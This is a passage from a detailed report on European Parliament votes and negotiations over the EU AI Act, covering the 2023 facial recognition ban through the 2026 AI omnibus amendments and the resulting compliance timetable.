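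Konečná's and Ernst's votes appear to conflict with the promise that all groups would support the deal. EDRi also wrote that members from all seven groups had agreed to it. But Biometric Update's *Everyone has an opinion about AI policies and regulations* attributed the April promise only to Parliament's four main political groups. If that is correct, Konečná and Ernst did not break a promise.

### The separate vote on facial recognition

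The committees comfortably confirmed the ban on live facial recognition, although the co-rapporteurs had expected a close result. Sources disagree about the numbers. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reported 58 votes in favour, 10 against and 36 abstentions. *AI Act* (2023), a press release from the European Pirates, whose members campaigned for the ban, gives "57:36:10" without labelling the numbers. The official roll-call list covers only the final vote on the whole text.

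The vote was most likely 57 for, 36 against and 10 abstaining. The Pirates used that order when they reported a plenary vote in June, and their figures add up to 103, the same total as in Parliament's press release, whereas Agence Europe's add up to 104. The EPP, which had 29 members in the final vote, had asked for this separate vote to oppose the ban, so it would be odd if only ten people had voted against it.

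S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left together had 57 members in the final vote, the same as the number of votes the Pirates report for the ban. This may be partly coincidence, since Ansip disliked the ban and Rooken, from the ECR, wanted one.

### From the committees to the plenary

The EPP tried again in the week before the plenary debate, tabling amendments to bring back exceptions much like the Commission's, including one for finding criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. According to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*, the move surprised Parliament because the group had already obtained the exception for recordings.

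According to The European Conservative, the EPP said the April agreement left it free to propose changes, but other groups denied this. Lagodinsky asked Schwab in the chamber whether he thought it right to stab his own negotiators in the back. Schwab replied that the EPP had also requested a separate vote in committee, so its position had been clear from the start. Earlier statements gave his reply some support. Euractiv had reported in April that the EPP had an exception, and Benifei himself had said in May that the ban on biometric identification was outside the compromise. The other groups could answer that the EPP had used its exception in committee and lost. Without the wording of the April agreement, it is impossible to say whether the EPP was allowed a second attempt.

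The substantive argument was about how quickly police could act. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member who had voted for the text in May, told the plenary that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing. "Every second counts," he said. Benifei answered that the committees' text already let police identify suspects from recordings, with a judge's approval, once someone had committed a crime. That would help police investigate a kidnapping, but less quickly, and would not help them prevent an attack.

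Opponents replied that the exceptions would become routine. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate in the Greens group, said that thousands of people are wanted under court orders at any time, so police would always have a reason to leave the system on. He also claimed that up to 99% of its alerts were false and that it had never found a terrorist. Vitanov doubted that it would catch anyone who was trying to hide. He described a Pentagon test in which soldiers got past an AI detection system by somersaulting, hiding in cardboard boxes and, in one case, dressing up as a tree. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish EPP member, complained that opponents kept bringing up China to silence legitimate concerns about security.

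On 14 June the plenary rejected the main EPP amendment to the ban by 335 votes to 235 (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). It also rejected, by 327 votes to 233, an accompanying paragraph which said that the benefits to safety could in some circumstances outweigh the risks. EDRi counted majorities of between 38 and 94 on the biometric votes. The majority on the paragraph was 94, but the majority on the amendment was 100, slightly above EDRi's range.

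Attempts to make the text stricter failed as well. The plenary rejected a ban on the automated monitoring of people's behaviour in public, which France was planning for the Paris Olympics, by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, according to the European Pirates' *Historic vote* (2023). It also rejected stronger fundamental rights assessments, compulsory accessibility for people with disabilities and a ban on using AI to push migrants back at the border. The committees' text remained unchanged.

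The plenary then adopted the negotiating mandate by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. In Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, Benifei said that a very large majority of the EPP had supported it and predicted that the group would be constructive. He spoke more sharply to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, telling them, "It’s better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face." The trilogues began that evening. The Council had asked for even wider exceptions for police than the Commission had, so Parliament's negotiators had to defend the ban against the member states' governments.

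## What did the members approve in February 2024, and have they stood by it since?

### From the mandate to the deal

Under Parliament's Rule 74, the two co-rapporteurs led its team in the trilogues, a committee chair or vice-chair presided, and each political group could send its shadow rapporteurs. Benifei and Tudorache therefore negotiated with the Council alongside the EPP's negotiators, while the dispute over facial recognition was still recent. EU Agenda, which copies the dates from Parliament's website, lists trilogues on 14 June, 18 July, 2–3 October, 24 October and 6–8 December 2023. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported that the last one took more than 37 hours.

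Parliament conceded most on facial recognition. It had sought a complete ban on live identification in public places but accepted three exceptions. Police may use it to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and present terrorist threat, and to look for people suspected of certain crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery. Each use needs authorisation and limits on time and place, Parliament said when it announced the deal. These exceptions resemble the Commission's original ones, which the EPP had failed to restore in June, but the negotiators cut the list of crimes from 32 to 16.

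The rules on searching recordings may also have loosened, or Parliament's first summary may have overstated how strict they were. In December, Parliament said that police could search recordings only for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime. By February, it said only that the search had to be "linked to a criminal offence". Live identification, which in December required a judge's approval, could now go ahead with "judicial or administrative authorisation". An overstated first summary is the likelier explanation, because a source had told Agence Europe that the text changed little in the last weeks.

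Two other bans became narrower. The ban on predictive policing now covered only predictions based solely on profiling a person or assessing their characteristics, so it no longer covered predictions by neighbourhood. The ban on emotion recognition still applied in workplaces and schools, but no longer to police and border guards.

Parliament's 2023 text had required every developer of a foundation model to assess and reduce risks. In the deal, Parliament kept binding duties for all developers of general-purpose models, but limited the duty to assess and reduce risks to those whose models pose a "systemic risk". All developers must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of their training material. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, test them by trying to make them fail, reduce the risks, report serious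 incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add others because of their reach.

After the December deal, France and Germany were still arguing for looser rules on the most powerful models, and Clark (2024), in *EU's AI Act passes crucial parliament vote*, wrote that it was unclear whether they would support the law at all. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024. Parliament's negotiators had insisted that developers in the upper tier could rely on a code of practice until the EU had formal standards. This seemingly technical detail later allowed the code's drafters to reopen part of the deal.

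The negotiators also reversed the "significant risk" test in Parliament's mandate. Under the final law, a listed system is high-risk unless its developer can show that it poses no such risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. The developer still judges its own product, as conservatives had wanted, but must document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people are always high-risk. This partly answers Konečná's 2023 objection, since software that ranks job applicants usually profiles them.

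The approved text kept Benifei's fundamental rights assessment but no longer required it of all users of high-risk systems. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to assess customers.

### The votes of February and March 2024

On 13 February 2024 the two committees approved the whole package in a single vote, by 71 to 8 with 7 abstentions, so members could no longer vote separately on facial recognition. Sixteen fewer people took part than in May 2023, but the share in favour barely changed, from 81% to 83%. Parliament's announcement gives only the totals, so we can't tell from it which of the May dissenters had changed their minds.

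Before the vote, Benifei called it a "historic day", and Cavazzini, still chairing IMCO, welcomed an "overwhelming majority". According to *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Baccini, 2024), Benifei said afterwards, "It is time to proceed with implementation."

The plenary also approved the law on 13 March, with 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu, a site that publishes Parliament's roll-call data, the EPP voted 153 to 1 in favour, with 4 abstentions, which is unsurprising given what it had regained on policing. The far-right ID group, which had split in committee, cast 41 of its 53 votes for the law. The Left opposed it by 21 votes to 4. The French government had resisted the rules on models, yet 65 of the 73 French members who voted backed the law, while 19 of 85 Germans abstained.

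### The objections

The sharpest criticism came from people who had supported Parliament's position in 2023. Marcel Kolaja, the Czech Pirate who had written CULT's opinion, praised that position but complained that "the national governments managed to cripple the AI Act". He and fellow Pirate Patrick Breyer refused to support the deal in Breyer's *Pirates don’t support flawed AI Act*, published on the day of the committee vote. By the plenary vote, they had said they would vote against it (European Pirates (2024)). Six members of their group, the Greens, voted against it.

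Breyer had argued in June 2023 that police would always have someone to look for. He later added that more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the crimes on the law's list. The limits on time and place are meant to prevent permanent surveillance, but police can apply again when an authorisation runs out. The limits' effectiveness therefore depends on how strict the authorising judges and officials are. Breyer expected little strictness from "illiberal governments such as Hungary's".

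He also said that police could search recordings "even for petty offences", a claim the February wording supports more than the December wording did. Kolaja was less bleak. He welcomed the ban on social scoring and was glad to have secured stricter rules for software that monitors students during online exams, which might mistake noise in a dormitory corridor for cheating. But he still thought the surveillance outweighed these two gains.

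Many in the EPP disliked the deal for other reasons. According to Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024), a week before the plenary vote Voss suggested how the Commission could repair the law's supposed weaknesses when applying it. His group voted for the text almost unanimously.

The co-rapporteurs defended the deal by pointing to its other provisions. In the plenary debate, as reported by the European Parliament, Benifei said that Europe would ban unacceptable practices and protect workers and citizens "thanks to Parliament". Tudorache called the Act "a starting point for a new model of governance built around technology" and said the task now was to put it into practice. Neither remark answers Breyer's point about arrest warrants. A better reply would have been that the Council had wanted wider exceptions than the Commission, and that without a deal, existing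 data protection law would have been the EU's only limit on police use of live facial recognition. Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that many other members praised what Parliament's team had won in the last trilogue.

### The letter about the code of practice

Benifei had promised in December 2023 that Parliament would "keep a close eye" on how the Commission carried out the law. After the 2024 election, Parliament set up a monitoring group to do this. Its co-chairs were Benifei for IMCO and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal new to Parliament, for LIBE. Kroet expected most of the group's discussions to take place in private (*MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*).

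The first big public dispute was over the code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, and companies in the upper tier could follow it to show they complied with the law. A March 2025 draft sorted the risks into two lists. Companies had to assess the risks on the first list but could choose whether to assess those on the second, which included risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

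Seven of Parliament's fourteen negotiators protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Benifei, Voss, Clune, Vitanov, Hahn, Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky signed it, along with Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council under the Spanish presidency. They wrote that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

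The signatories made the legal argument that the drafters had confused whether a model belongs in the upper tier, which depends on its capabilities or reach, with which risks its developer then has to assess. They held that once a model is in the upper tier, its developer has to assess all the systemic risks it may pose, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights and "society as a whole" alongside health and safety. They worried that developers might take extreme political positions with their models or make it easier to manipulate elections. They also cited EU case law under which only legislators can settle the essential rules of a law, and asked Virkkunen to reject any code that failed to reflect this.

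The drafters had a reasonable answer, since the same definition limits systemic risks to those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models can discriminate too. But that is a reason to assess each risk separately, and it does not obviously justify making a whole category optional.

The letter is strong evidence of what the negotiators thought they had agreed. Voss and Hahn had spent two years trying to lighten the law for business, and they had no obvious interest in adding to developers' duties. Clune and Vitanov signed even though they had left Parliament by then. Tudorache, who had also left, did not sign, but this is little evidence of his views, since people fail to sign letters for many reasons. Nobody from the ECR, ID or The Left signed.

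The final code, published in July 2025, included part of what they wanted. Companies that sign it have to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole when they look for systemic risks. But they must assess only four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company can still consider discrimination, for example, and conclude that its model does not pose a systemic risk of it. The code remains important because, by October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested formal standards for these models (European Parliament).

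### Reopening the law: the AI omnibus

The Commission proposed changing the Act on 19 November 2025, mainly because companies were supposed to meet the rules for listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the standards explaining how to do so did not exist. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and many member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the law.

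The AI omnibus proposed much more than a delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) lists about a dozen changes. The Commission wanted to stop requiring developers to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk, though registration had been one of the conditions for letting them make that judgment. It also wanted to let all developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data to check for bias, under safeguards; Parliament had allowed this only for high-risk systems. Finally, it wanted to end companies' duty to teach their staff about AI, a duty Jurzyca had mocked in 2023. The Commission expected this last change to produce more than half of the proposal's estimated savings of €429.5 million a year.

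Industry groups mostly welcomed the omnibus. The consumer organisation BEUC thought it went far beyond targeted changes, and the EU's data protection authorities opposed ending the registration requirement. Niestadt warned that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original trilogues.

IMCO and LIBE shared the file again after another dispute over which committee should lead. The new co-rapporteurs were McNamara for LIBE and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, for IMCO. Kokalari had voted against the text in committee in May 2023 and, as Euronews (2023) noted, was one of the few to vote against it in plenary that June. Benifei, Voss, Hahn and Van Sparrentak, who had defended the trilogue deal in the letter, returned as shadow rapporteurs to renegotiate it.

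Kokalari wanted to postpone the high-risk rules and remove overlaps with product safety law, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. She said Europe should make AI easier to use and "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". In 2023, Voss had made a similar complaint about overlapping laws. McNamara said less about competitiveness. He welcomed a compromise that "at least the centrist parties" could accept and a new ban on "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. Members pressed for the ban after a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot.

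The committees' main change was to fix the start dates of the high-risk rules at 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed these dates as final deadlines, with the rules starting earlier if it confirmed that standards or similar tools were ready. Fixed dates gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start. They also removed the Commission's control over the timing, which had worried some members; *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) described resistance in Parliament to giving the Commission more power over both the schedule and enforcement. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, had asked for the same two dates.

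The committees allowed sensitive data to be used in bias checks only where "strictly necessary". They adopted their position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The plenary backed it eight days later by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament).

Negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reported that the committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. Support fell in the plenary vote of 16 June, mainly because the right abstained. The table compares that vote, as recorded in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, with the vote on the original law. Each entry gives votes for, votes against and abstentions. The Patriots and ESN are right-wing groups formed after the 2024 election,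 when ID ceased to exist.

| Political group | AI Act, March 2024 | AI omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | 153 – 1 – 4 | 167 – 0 – 1 |
| S&D | 129 – 0 – 1 | 114 – 4 – 11 |
| Renew | 80 – 2 – 7 | 57 – 0 – 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 58 – 6 – 0 | 35 – 2 – 9 |
| ECR | 38 – 8 – 13 | 13 – 0 – 62 |
| ID | 41 – 1 – 11 | – |
| Patriots | – | 20 – 6 – 51 |
| ESN | – | 0 – 0 – 22 |
| The Left | 4 – 21 – 4 | 8 – 31 – 2 |
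| NI | 20 – 7 – 9 | 9 – 14 – 5 |
| **Total** | **523 – 46 – 49** | **423 – 57 – 174** |

According to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the ECR abstained because it thought the omnibus simplified too little. Renew, the Patriots and ESN had the same complaint, although most of Renew voted in favour. The Greens and The Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, but they welcomed the nudifier ban. Most Greens voted for the deal, while most of The Left voted against it.

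These group positions are only a rough guide to what Hahn or Van Sparrentak thought, but they show how much the debate had changed. In 2024 the fiercest opponents of the deal said it protected people too little. By 2026 most of those who withheld their support wanted to cut the law further, while the groups that had written it were voting to delay its central obligations.

Kokalari got only part of what she wanted on product safety. The committees had asked for lighter obligations for a range of regulated products, including medical devices, radio equipment and toys. The final text exempts only machinery from the Act's direct application and lets the Commission add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. For other products, the Commission must publish guidance on complying at the lowest cost (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*).

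The Council gave its approval on 29 June. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, as Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* pointed out. In December 2026 the timetable stands as follows:

- The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025.
- The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.
- Most of the remaining rules have applied since 2 August 2026.
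- The nudifier ban has applied since 2 December 2026. So has the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems that were on the market before August. Parliament had wanted that duty a month earlier and the Commission two months later.
- Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027.
- The rules for listed high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and border control, start on 2 December 2027.
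- The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

Most of the standards whose absence justified the delay are still missing. The standards bodies published the first, on how companies should manage the quality of their AI systems, in October 2026.
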